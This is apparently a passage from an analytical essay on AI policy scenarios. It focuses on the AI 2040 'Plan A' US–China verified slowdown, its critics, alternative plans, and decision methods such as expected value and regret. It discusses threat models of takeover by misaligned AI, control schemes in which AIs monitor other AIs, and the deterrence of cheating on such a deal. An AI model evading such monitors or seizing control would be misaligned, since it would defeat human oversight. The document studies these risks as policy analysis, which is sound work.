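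Backcasting produces a list of conditions with deadlines. Unlike backcasting, scenario scrutiny starts from the present and accounts for how opponents might react. A backcast can show that the office needs money in 2027 without explaining why the ministry would provide it. Backcasts are also open to Kokotajlo's 2021 complaint about stories built to reach a chosen ending. The two methods work well together because a backcast identifies what a plan needs and scrutiny tests whether anyone would provide it.

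In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a third approach, which he called nearcasting. A nearcast assumes that a crucial event, such as the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world, happens soon and under conditions much like today's. Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that expected to build such an AI within a year, and asked how it could use existing methods to align the AI.

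A nearcast avoids guesses about future inventions and institutions, so it can show where a plan depends on things that don't exist yet. Suppose the American and Chinese presidents signed an AI treaty this winter. Inspectors could visit large data centres and count the chips, but they would have trouble proving whether those chips were training a new model or serving customers. Any plan that relies on such proof has to explain who will invent the equipment needed to provide it, and when. A nearcast is a poor test of whether the world could reach a goal by 2040, because it leaves no time for anything to change.

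### The path in AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project applies scenario scrutiny to its own policy. Thomas Larsen led the work, with five co-authors including Kokotajlo and Lifland. They assume that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if companies continued at full speed, and describe how the United States and China could delay it until 2040.

In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and by then the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. In 2029 the new president proposes ending the AI race, and China accepts. The first measures are crude. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training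 stops, though existing models keep serving customers. By the end of the year, most countries have joined.

Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Members slow down whenever they need time to be confident the next step is safe. Nearly all AI research becomes public so outsiders can see how companies train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Because no company can keep its discoveries secret, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

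The fourth principle is that members must be able to reverse the growth in computing power. Otherwise, if the deal collapsed after ten years, a new race would begin with far more chips than the old one had. China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy these data centres to keep its rival from seizing them.

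Companies keep training better models inside inspected data centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In 2035 AI matches or surpasses the top human experts in every field, and the members pause. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. Nobody fully trusts them, so AIs from other companies watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The authors put the pause at this point because they think such controls can contain an AI of roughly human ability but not a superintelligence. By 2040 researchers trust the best AIs enough to give them the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and the move to superintelligence begins.

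Even with this slowdown, change would feel extremely fast. Hamamoto reports that the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. A payment to every American adult, funded by fees on computing power and robots, rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. By the late 2030s, most Americans have no paid work.

*AI 2040* doesn't recommend waiting much longer because its authors expect the deal to weaken. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Iran nuclear agreement lasted barely two years, while the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before the last one expired in 2026. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the authors' estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the deal would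 have roughly an even chance of staying intact from 2029 to 2040 and about a one-in-four chance of lasting twenty years.

Undeclared computing power sets another limit. The authors expect inspectors to miss about 1 percent of the world's AI chips, and estimate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, better chips and methods gradually reduce the computing power a dangerous AI needs.

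These estimates depend on how much a shortage of chips slows research. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess that a tenth of the computing power would make the takeoff six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. At the low end, a takeoff that would have lasted one year would take three and a half, which would leave the members much less time to solve alignment than the story gives them.

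### The missing equipment

The AI Futures Project learned most from a problem it ran into while writing its scenario. It wanted the United States and China to pause before either built a superhuman coder, but neither country would rely on a pause it could not check, and much of the equipment for checking did not exist. So the group went back and added a crash programme to develop that equipment, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines. The group reports that this changed what it wants governments to do now.

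Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment would take one or two years to develop. If inspectors need it in 2029, work has to start by 2027, or earlier to allow for delays. A president who waited until the crisis to fund it would have a willing partner but no way to check whether that partner was keeping its promises.

The equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the cost of the first devices at less than $10 billion and say the devices would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Friedman is much less hopeful about the schedule. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, engineers have not started or are behind on core tasks such as physical inspection and monitoring at scale. Yet in the story they go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement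 in about three years.

This is the clearest case in which scrutinizing a scenario improved a real plan, though only the authors have described it. The story added a deadline to an idea already familiar from nuclear treaties, that rivals need a way to check each other. The 2029 chapter itself opens with Ronald Reagan's "Trust, but verify".

Readers can also use the story to look for gaps its authors missed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no real decision procedures and so is only half a deal. Suppose American regulators conclude in 2033 that a stronger model is safe and Chinese regulators disagree. The two countries are supposed to raise the limit together, but somebody has to decide whether to raise it. If either side can refuse, it can hold back the other's economy until it gets a concession on something else. If neither can refuse, China may have to accept an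 AI it considers dangerous.

Larsen lists several open questions of his own. For instance, the story needs the members to agree eventually on whether AI models can be protected from theft. In the story, they become confident about this by January 2030. They could safely stay paused for longer, but if they never agreed, the plan would not get past its first year.

### What the authors assumed and what they predicted

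The AI Futures Project calls Plan A primarily a recommendation, but it treats the effects of adopting the plan as predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten, America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever it benefits them. Plan A therefore assumes the president's offer in 2029 and predicts that China accepts it.

This is a reasonable way to test whether a policy would work if a government adopted it, but it cannot show that the government would adopt it. The American president is an actor too, and a path is reachable only if the president has a credible reason to take the first step. Friedman objects that authors stress-testing a policy cannot simply assume the political change it depends on.

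Friedman also thinks the story gives each country the other's strengths. America suddenly directs its companies as firmly as China does, even though Congress, the courts and private owners could all resist. China becomes as open to auditors as America, despite the secrecy and party control that are central to how it is governed. A reader of the project's launch announcement noticed that the AI companies also stay in private hands throughout the story. If voters fear these companies and the president believes superintelligence is near, the government has a strong motive to take them over, and candidates who promise to do so might win.

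The prediction about China has more support. The argument is that China would share many American fears and would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders may understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control to an international system that exposes their research and limits their military.

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger does not guarantee a deal both sides would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Two of the critics thezvi quotes make the opposite complaint, doubting that China would sign anything that left America ahead. Hamamoto reports that the countries in the story divide computing power and robots, with 35% going to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to the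 rest of the world, so China accepts a little over half as much as America.

Both complaints could be right, in which case no division would satisfy both countries. Whether an acceptable division exists depends largely on what each side expects to happen without a deal. A government that sees a 5 percent chance of the race ending in disaster will give up little to stop it, but one that sees a 60 percent chance may accept a smaller share than its rival's. The deal therefore requires leaders in both countries to become seriously frightened at about the same time. The authors expect the evidence to frighten them, which is plausible if AI keeps improving as they expect. But this is the weakest point in the path, because leaders who see the same evidence may draw different conclusions.

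The exposure of the data centres in Canada and Mongolia is supposed to discourage cheating, since a country that breaks the deal loses the chips. But Friedman points out that in a crisis, one side could be tempted to seize the data centres before the other side destroys them. He also notes that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own. Canadian voters would have a say in whether China could build there.

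Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as hotlines, limited inspections of declared civilian sites and shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities. Each requires less trust and gives the United States and China practice in working together. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that by September 2026 the two countries had said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break. Such talks could lead to a hotline fairly soon, but they are a long way from letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

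### The authors' own odds

The authors don't expect their plan to happen. In a supplement that both Hamamoto and Friedman cite, individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance. Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more possible deals. All five authors who gave estimates think it more likely that the race will continue.

Even a deal would not guarantee a good future. Hamamoto reports that Lifland's median estimates for a Plan A beginning in early 2029 are a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 percent chance of a great future. Multiplying the 42 percent by the probability that the deal happens gives a roughly 1 to 6 percent chance of getting from today to a great future through such a deal.

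Even with such a low figure, parts of Plan A are worth pursuing because they are useful without the rest. Inspection equipment would help with almost any agreement, including a much narrower one, and Congress could require more openness from AI companies without asking China. By contrast, an American data centre in Mongolia makes sense only as part of a nearly complete deal. The equipment is therefore the part to work on first for anyone who likes the plan but doubts it will happen.

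Reactions to the plan have already changed the order of its steps. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he somewhat regretted a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks America should probably regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Domestic rules may be easier to pass, and they would show China that America accepts the limits it is asking China to accept. Rodriguez and Cox add that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

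Putting domestic limits first means fewer steps are needed before anything useful happens. Hamamoto reports that the project has since suggested such limits, including a rule that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave less for building the next model. Larsen wants somebody to write this domestic-first version as a full scenario. The writer would have to explain why American companies and politicians would accept the limits before China had agreed to anything.

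Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that he was encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. The first step is a little more credible now that companies that might have fought such a law have begun to accept the idea.

### Ngo's charge of selective optimism

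Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped the authors improve Plan A as they wrote it, criticizes it for selective optimism. He regards it as an optimistic forecast, and mixing hope with prediction makes it hard to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, the story doesn't make clear whether the authors consider 2040 the ideal date for the handover to AI or the latest date that politics would allow. Ngo himself would prefer a much slower handover.

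According to thezvi, so would the authors, and Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates their hopes from their expectations. Astral Codex Ten goes further, explaining that superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow" and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them until 2100. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. The year in the title is therefore not really a forecast or a recommendation. This rather supports Ngo's charge, and most readers will remember the title without ever opening the supplement.

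Ngo advised removing the dates after the deal. thezvi disagrees because critics would mock a scenario without dates. The dates before 2029 show when somebody has to start building inspection equipment. After the deal, though, progress is supposed to depend on how quickly researchers make AI safe, so fixed dates give readers little information and may mislead them.

Ngo also questions whether America and China are bound to race. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence, which would make their leaders cautious, and he worries that talk of a race helps to cause one. Larsen and thezvi reply that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a story that ignored it would persuade nobody there. That is sound advice on persuasion, but it doesn't address Ngo's worry. If the race exists partly because each side expects it, the easiest path to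 a good future might begin with leaders discovering that they both want to slow down for domestic reasons.

Ngo's last objection is that the story moves too fast. AI's test scores have risen much faster than its effects on the world, and he sees no good reason to expect this gap to close suddenly. Hamamoto cites a similar complaint from James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who seriously doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50 percent growth in a single year.

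In thezvi's view, slower growth would not change the main recommendation. That is true of the inspections and the pause, but the large payments to citizens, which help keep the public content during a decade of upheaval, depend on the growth. Slower growth would probably also mean fewer lost jobs, so the deal might be no less popular, but politicians would have less reason to sign it in 2029. If AI is still an ordinary technology by then, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, Plan A would impose heavy burdens to prevent something that was not about to happen.

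### Two paths without a grand bargain

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, has published AI Pathways, a pair of positive scenarios that do not begin with a treaty between superpowers. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts. The institute presents them as plausible under certain conditions and recommends neither. It has also turned milestones from both into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, so that other people can estimate whether each will happen.

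In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. A medical system might find a promising drug and explain its reasoning, while people decide whether to test it. This path requires tools that deliver most of the benefits people expect from AGI, and developers who refrain from building more independent systems.

The second condition is much harder to meet. An AI that acts alone saves its user the time and money spent approving every step. A company that sells only tools will therefore lose customers to one that sells agents, unless the law or the threat of lawsuits keeps both from doing so. If only one country restricts agents, its companies will still lose customers abroad. An international ban would also need inspectors. They would find it harder to tell a tool from an agent than to count chips, because a user can turn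 many tools into agents by letting them run repeatedly without supervision. Coding agents were already widely used by early 2026, so this path now requires companies to stop selling products they already offer.

Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader replied that only one of 39 people in an Effective Altruism Forum survey had voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project answered that most of the experts saw Tool AI as a temporary stage that would keep open the option of building AGI later. That makes the path easier to accept, but it doesn't settle what would justify moving beyond tools or who would decide.

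The other scenario describes decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration (d/acc), in which many groups develop technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as secure hardware, defences against pandemics and local energy supplies. For example, a town buys batteries and earns money by helping to stabilise the national grid. When the grid fails, the town disconnects and uses its own power. The town has a reason to buy the batteries even if nobody else does, so the path can begin almost anywhere without a treaty.

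The scenario requires local systems to pay for themselves, but one reader objected that batteries able to supply a town for several days are still far too expensive. The scenario acknowledges that rich communities would protect themselves first and leave poorer ones exposed. It also requires defences to improve at least as fast as the means of attack, and it fails if any company or government gains AI so powerful that local defences stop mattering.

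The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who contributed to the d/acc scenario, doesn't know whether AI will remain a normal technology or become superintelligent by around 2030. In a post quoted by thezvi, he argues that defensive technologies are worth building in either case. thezvi agrees but doubts that they would be enough against superintelligence. A town with its own batteries and a well-defended computer network would be much safer from hackers and power cuts, but it would have no influence over whether OpenBrain kept using Agent-4.

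## Deciding which paths are better or worse

When people can reach more than one future, they have to decide which path to prefer. That decision depends on how good the outcome would be, how likely the path is to lead there, and how bad things would get if it failed. For example, the tax office could dismiss all its clerks and let AI answer every letter within minutes. If this worked, taxpayers would get excellent service. But it is less likely to work than a slower system with twelve clerks, and if it failed, nobody in the office would know how to answer letters.

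People who disagree about a path often disagree about only one of these judgements. Two officials may both give an AI treaty a 10 percent chance of success. One supports the treaty because she thinks a failed one would leave the world where it was, and the other opposes it because he thinks a failed one would lead to war. More evidence about the chance of success would not bring them closer to agreement.

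### Five standards and how they conflict

Writers on AI mostly judge outcomes by five standards, though few list all five. Survival means humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future. Spread of power means no person, company or government can rule everyone else. Prosperity means people have what they need and more. Consent means the people who must live with an outcome had a say in it, and reversibility means they can undo it if it turns out badly.

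The AI Futures Project cares most about whether humanity survives and how widely power is shared. It expects the present race to end either in extinction or with a tiny group controlling the world's only superintelligent AIs. It guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on, perhaps because they see themselves as the lesser evil.

These two standards can conflict. Suppose fifty companies build advanced AI and each has a 1 percent chance a year of making a fatal mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. A single laboratory with a 10 percent chance a year would be ten times as careless as any of the companies, but the overall risk would be only about a quarter as high. However, whoever controlled that laboratory could rule the world. Plan A tries to ease the conflict by having dozens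 of companies publish their research, so that outsiders can catch a mistake before it becomes fatal.

Plan A does less well on consent and reversibility. In the story, every American adult receives about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere receive $9,000 on average. Hamamoto reports that the authors don't consider this fair and call it a concession to political reality. By 2040, people have handed so much over to AIs that they could no longer shut them all down. One commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* finds a handover in barely more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Better odds of success would not win over this commenter, who objects to the outcome the plan aims for.

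Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the strategy with the lowest risk of an AI catastrophe is not always the best one, because AI might help people survive other dangers and AI systems may come to have interests that matter morally. The group also wants plans to keep reducing the risk over time. A plan that holds the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year allows a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century.

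### Testing a policy in several futures

Planners stress-test a policy by imagining it in each of several scenarios and asking where it would fail. The Government Office for Science recommends using its five scenarios this way. A department takes a scenario, works out what it would mean for its own area, and asks how the policy would perform and how it would need to change.

Convergence Analysis recommends the same approach for strategies against AI catastrophe, because forecasts have given too little guidance. In one forecasting tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of extinction for months, and neither group persuaded the other. Convergence Analysis suggests judging each strategy against threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, and theories of victory, which describe how the world could avoid one. It thinks theories of victory may be more useful,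 since aiming at one outcome is easier than avoiding a dozen. But some theories of victory hold only in certain futures, such as those where alignment turns out to be easy.

Planners also have to test combinations of factors. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law in which Hua and Belfield identified factors that could combine in 486 ways. They examined most factors separately to avoid judging every combination. But someone who generally prefers AGI in twenty years to AGI in five might prefer five if alignment is easy, and examining one factor at a time would not reveal this.

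CFG's *AI Preparedness* stress-tests more than 40 policies for Europe. Evaluators rated each policy's urgency, difficulty, political prospects and performance in CFG's five scenarios, then picked their ten favourites. One of the twenty policies CFG kept is to unify Europe's capital markets, so that AI companies can raise large sums without dealing with 27 sets of rules. CFG considers this critical if a few firms dominate AI or the superpowers race, and useful but less urgent if progress slows.

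The result depends on the evaluators' opinions, since nobody modelled the policies' effects. CFG rated the policies one at a time but warns that they work only as a system, and that adopting only some of them would not bring partial benefits. A government that adopts half the list therefore can't rely on the ratings. Because CFG favoured policies that help in every scenario and are politically feasible, many of those on the list concern investment, expertise and cyber defence. The list gives little help with choices that are right in one future and wrong in another, such as whether to slow AI down.

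Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, replaces the handful of stories with a computer model. Analysts test a proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They find the futures in which the policy does badly and work out what those futures have in common. A retraining scheme might fail, for example, whenever AI takes over more than a fifth of office jobs within three years. The analysts then change the policy to deal with that weakness and run the model again.

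With this method, officials don't have to agree on the odds of every future before they start. They only have to decide at the end whether the conditions that would still make the policy fail are likely enough to worry about. Water planners can use the method because they have good models of rivers and reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model of superintelligence, so for AI the method is mostly useful for narrower questions about jobs, energy or public spending.

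### Expected value and regret

An invented example shows how the choice of rule can change the decision. A labour ministry can spend its entire fixed budget on retraining office workers to use AI (Policy P), save it all in a fund to support people who lose their jobs (Policy R), or divide it between the two (Policy Q). The ministry scores each policy from 0 to 100 in three worlds: one where AI progress slows, one where it continues and one where it takes off.

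| Policy (invented scores) | Slow | Continued | Takeoff | Expected value at odds of 50, 35 and 15% | Expected value at odds of 30, 40 and 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: retraining | 90 | 60 | 10 | 67.5 | 54 | 50 |
| Q: both | 75 | 65 | 40 | 66.25 | 60.5 | 20 |
| R: support fund | 35 | 45 | 60 | 42.25 | 46.5 | 55 |

To find a policy's expected value, the ministry multiplies each score by the chance of that world and adds up the results. P has a slightly higher expected value than Q if a takeoff has a 15 percent chance, and Q has a clearly higher one if the chance is 30 percent. If the continued world keeps its 35 percent, the two policies tie when the chance of a takeoff is about 18 percent. The ministry therefore only has to decide whether the chance is above or below about 18 percent, and doesn't need a precise forecast.

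When the ministry uses expected value, it assumes that it can estimate the odds and that points gained in one world make up for points lost in another. That is reasonable when the stakes are moderate. It's much harder to accept if a score of 10 means that millions of families can't pay their rent, because those families don't benefit from the 90 points the policy would have scored in another world.

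Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best available score in the same world. In a takeoff, P scores 10 and R scores 60, so the regret from choosing P is 50. Q never falls more than 20 points short of the best policy, so a ministry that wants to minimise its largest regret picks Q.

This rule doesn't require probabilities, but it gives an unlikely world as much influence as a likely one. The choice of scenarios can therefore change which policy it picks. If the ministry had left out the takeoff scenario, the largest regrets would have been 5 for P and 15 for Q, and the rule would have picked P. Adding a policy to the list can also change the regrets, because if the new policy beats the best score in a world, every other policy's regret in that world rises.

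An analyst using robust decision making would ask why P fails in a takeoff instead of choosing among the three policies. Suppose it fails because the ministry has signed long contracts for courses that nobody needs any more. The ministry could pay a little extra for contracts it can cancel and move the unspent money into the support fund. If this fourth policy scored 84, 60 and 42, it would have the highest expected value at both sets of odds, and its largest regret would be only 18.

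### The plans the AI 2040 authors compared

*AI 2040* compares the American president's options in 2029 in this way. Plan A is the verified slowdown with China. Hamamoto describes the alternatives as follows.

In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the extra time for safety work. It merges the leading American companies' AI work into one project under the president's control. China retaliates, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to AIs and moving closer to war.

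In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety for at least a month. A stronger version, C+, uses domestic regulation to gain at least two months. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. Plan S halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years. Existing models keep running, but governments ban research into better algorithms.

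Eli Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his medians, with the risk of takeover calculated from his estimated chance of avoiding a takeover. The last column gives the range of estimates across five authors.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
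|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: using up the lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D, mainly because it allows more time for safety research, but he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. He estimates that safety researchers would do a million person-years of work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. He gives no figures for Plan S in this comparison.

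The other authors differ widely on the size of the risk. Their estimates of the chance of a takeover range from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo) under Plan D, and from 19 to 30 percent under Plan A. Even the highest estimate for Plan A is therefore lower than the lowest for Plan D. Because they wrote the plan, their agreement is not independent support, but it does show that people can disagree widely about how hard alignment is and still rank the two plans the same way.

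The table also has no column for how bad each failure would be. Plan B looks a little better than C+ on takeover risk and equal to it on great futures, but a failed Plan B could mean a war between nuclear powers. The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B, partly because a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

Someone deciding what to campaign for has to combine the last two columns. By Lifland's medians, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A adds 0.32 points to the chance of a great future, while moving it to C+ adds 0.15. Plan A is therefore the better cause unless the same effort would move more than twice as much probability to C+, which is quite possible because C+ doesn't need China's agreement.

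Making the race safer may be worth as much as trying to end it. Greenblatt (2025) described an earlier set of plans, ranging from a ten-year international slowdown (A) to a path with almost no safety effort (E), and estimated the takeover risk at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. In that version of Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with little support. Charbel Raphael multiplied each plan's risk by its probability. Plan D has a 45 percent probability and a 45 percent risk, so it contributes about 20 of the 38 percentage points of total risk. On these figures, cutting Plan D's risk from 45 to 40 percent would reduce the total by 2.25 points, compared with 1.9 points for shifting five points of probability from D to A.

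### The strongest rivals to Plan A

Larsen names four other plans that might be as good as Plan A: an indefinite halt, domestic regulation first, a single international project and limits on computing hardware.

Plan S, the indefinite halt, has the great advantage of simplicity. Under Plan A, regulators have to decide repeatedly whether a stronger model is safe, and one wrong answer could be fatal, whereas Plan S allows no stronger models until the ban ends. *AI 2040* says Plan S might be better than its own plan, but expects even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then restart with less progress on alignment, because researchers would have had only today's AIs to study and work with.

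Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies alignment, doubts that this extra progress would be real. In comments quoted by thezvi, he argues that people who use AIs to work on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. So the choice between the plans depends on how long a deal would last and on whether AIs of roughly human ability can help solve alignment, since Plan A adds danger for little benefit if they can't.

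Regulating domestically first would limit American companies before any deal with China. The AI Futures Project's proposals from August 2026 include reserving a quarter of computing power for safety work that outsiders can see. Another would allow companies to automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research and should spend something like a tenth. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut would slow the takeoff sixfold. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, Kokotajlo's fivefold cut would make the takeoff about 3.5 times slower. This assumes that no foreign rival catches up in the meantime, and the usual objection to acting alone is that one might.

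In Larsen's version of a "CERN for AI", a single international project would develop the most advanced AI while governments kept every other project well behind. This would end the race between companies, but it is also the clearest case of conflict between ensuring survival and spreading power. CFG uses the same name for a milder proposal, a European-led institution that would have enough computing power to train its own leading models and would compete with other developers.

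Countries would limit hardware much as they limit arms, by agreeing on how many advanced chips they may own or buy. This option answers the most serious criticism of how Plan A could fail.

### What happens if the deal collapses

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, made that criticism in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building data centres. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wooden towers for studying the fire. By his reading of the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

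He assumes that ten times the computing power makes a takeoff five times as fast. A hundredfold increase then makes it 5² = 25 times as fast, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033. A ten-thousandfold increase makes it 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, so the same takeoff would last less than a day if the deal collapsed in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the members had banned as too dangerous, and a country that broke the deal could immediately start using all of them.

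A reader replied that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a company has. That makes a one-day takeoff hard to believe, but even a two-month takeoff would give governments little time to react. However, a takeoff in 2037 would begin with seven more years of alignment research than one in 2030. Whether Plan A leaves the world better or worse off after a collapse depends on whether the speed of the takeoff or the extra research matters more, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

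The AI Futures Project's main proposal to deter cheating is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country places its data centres within the rival's reach and uses chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them coded permission. Davidson doubts that this threat would work, because the victim would have to detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, before the cheating country could copy its new AI to a safe place.

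The victim would also have to be willing to punish the cheat. Punishment would mean losing its own data centres too, so the fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking in nuclear deterrence could here stop it from punishing a cheat. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. The plan gives it a little over half as much computing power as America, but it would have only a tenth as much if both countries were left with just the chips they keep in storage.

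Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then ruin both countries within hours. It would also mean trusting AIs with an irreversible decision during the years when the plan assumes people can't yet trust them.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could rely mainly on limiting computing power, and adds that this version would be easier to enforce. However, Davidson thinks it is probably safer to make AI more capable with huge models that reason in readable language than with clever small ones that reason in numbers. Better algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. He still leans towards software but isn't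 sure, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

Davidson also worries that if Plan A collapsed, China could win the new race and become dominant, leaving the world under a single dictator, because the plan brings China close to America in chips and level with it in algorithms. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

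### The case against slowing down

Some critics reject the ranking because they think a slowdown is the worse path. According to thezvi, the strongest and loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence is not coming soon. He disagrees about the timing but accepts that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Lifland's comparison can't resolve this disagreement because its figures are conditional on a takeoff happening.

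Others fear the plan more than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Hamamoto reports that the policy commentator Séb Krier sees risks in expanding state power in the name of transparency. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan disperses power and that the American government already has strong powers over AI companies through export controls and the Defense Production Act. This is true, but putting inspectors in every large data centre would add considerably to those powers, and a government could misuse them. Someone who values dispersed power more than survival, or who thinks the threat to survival is small, can reasonably prefer the risks of the race.

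Some people expect the market to solve alignment as AI develops. For them, delay means years without new medicines and without help against other dangers. Suppose a great future is worth a fifth less if it arrives nine years late. Racing would then be better than even a slowdown that was certain to succeed, as long as racing had more than an 80 percent chance of success. Lifland estimates the chance of success at 10 percent for the race and 42 percent for Plan A. By those estimates, racing would be better only if the delay destroyed more than three-quarters of the value. So the two sides disagree much more about the danger of racing than about how much would be lost by waiting. Waiting would also harm old people more than healthy children, because nine years may be all the time that a person of eighty has left.

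## Measuring how closely events follow a written scenario

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends partly on how soon a takeoff would otherwise begin. AI 2027 can help with that question long after its publication because it contains many dates and figures. As each date passes, readers can compare the scenario with what happened and correct the part still ahead.

### The pace multiplier

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo describe a four-step method. A forecaster first writes a concrete account of how the future will go, and then waits. Next, the forecaster checks whether events are roughly following the account or have gone in a different direction and, if they are following it, estimates how fast. Finally, the forecaster lengthens or shortens the timeline for the rest of the account to match that pace.

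The estimate makes sense only if events pass the check. If a war had destroyed the world's chip factories in 2025, it would be meaningless to call AI progress 20 percent as fast as in AI 2027, because events would no longer be following that scenario.

The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI was valued at that amount in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

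The result depends on which day of each month is used. Counting from 3 April, "June" could mean 1.9 to 2.9 months and "October" 5.9 to 6.9, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49. The published figure for valuation was 0.44. A private company's valuation also changes only when someone buys its shares, so it may not reflect months of growth.

### Two gradings of AI 2027

The first grading covered predictions up to the end of 2025 and put overall progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Some of the comparisons behind that estimate follow.

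| Indicator | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors doubt that any company had trained a model much larger than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

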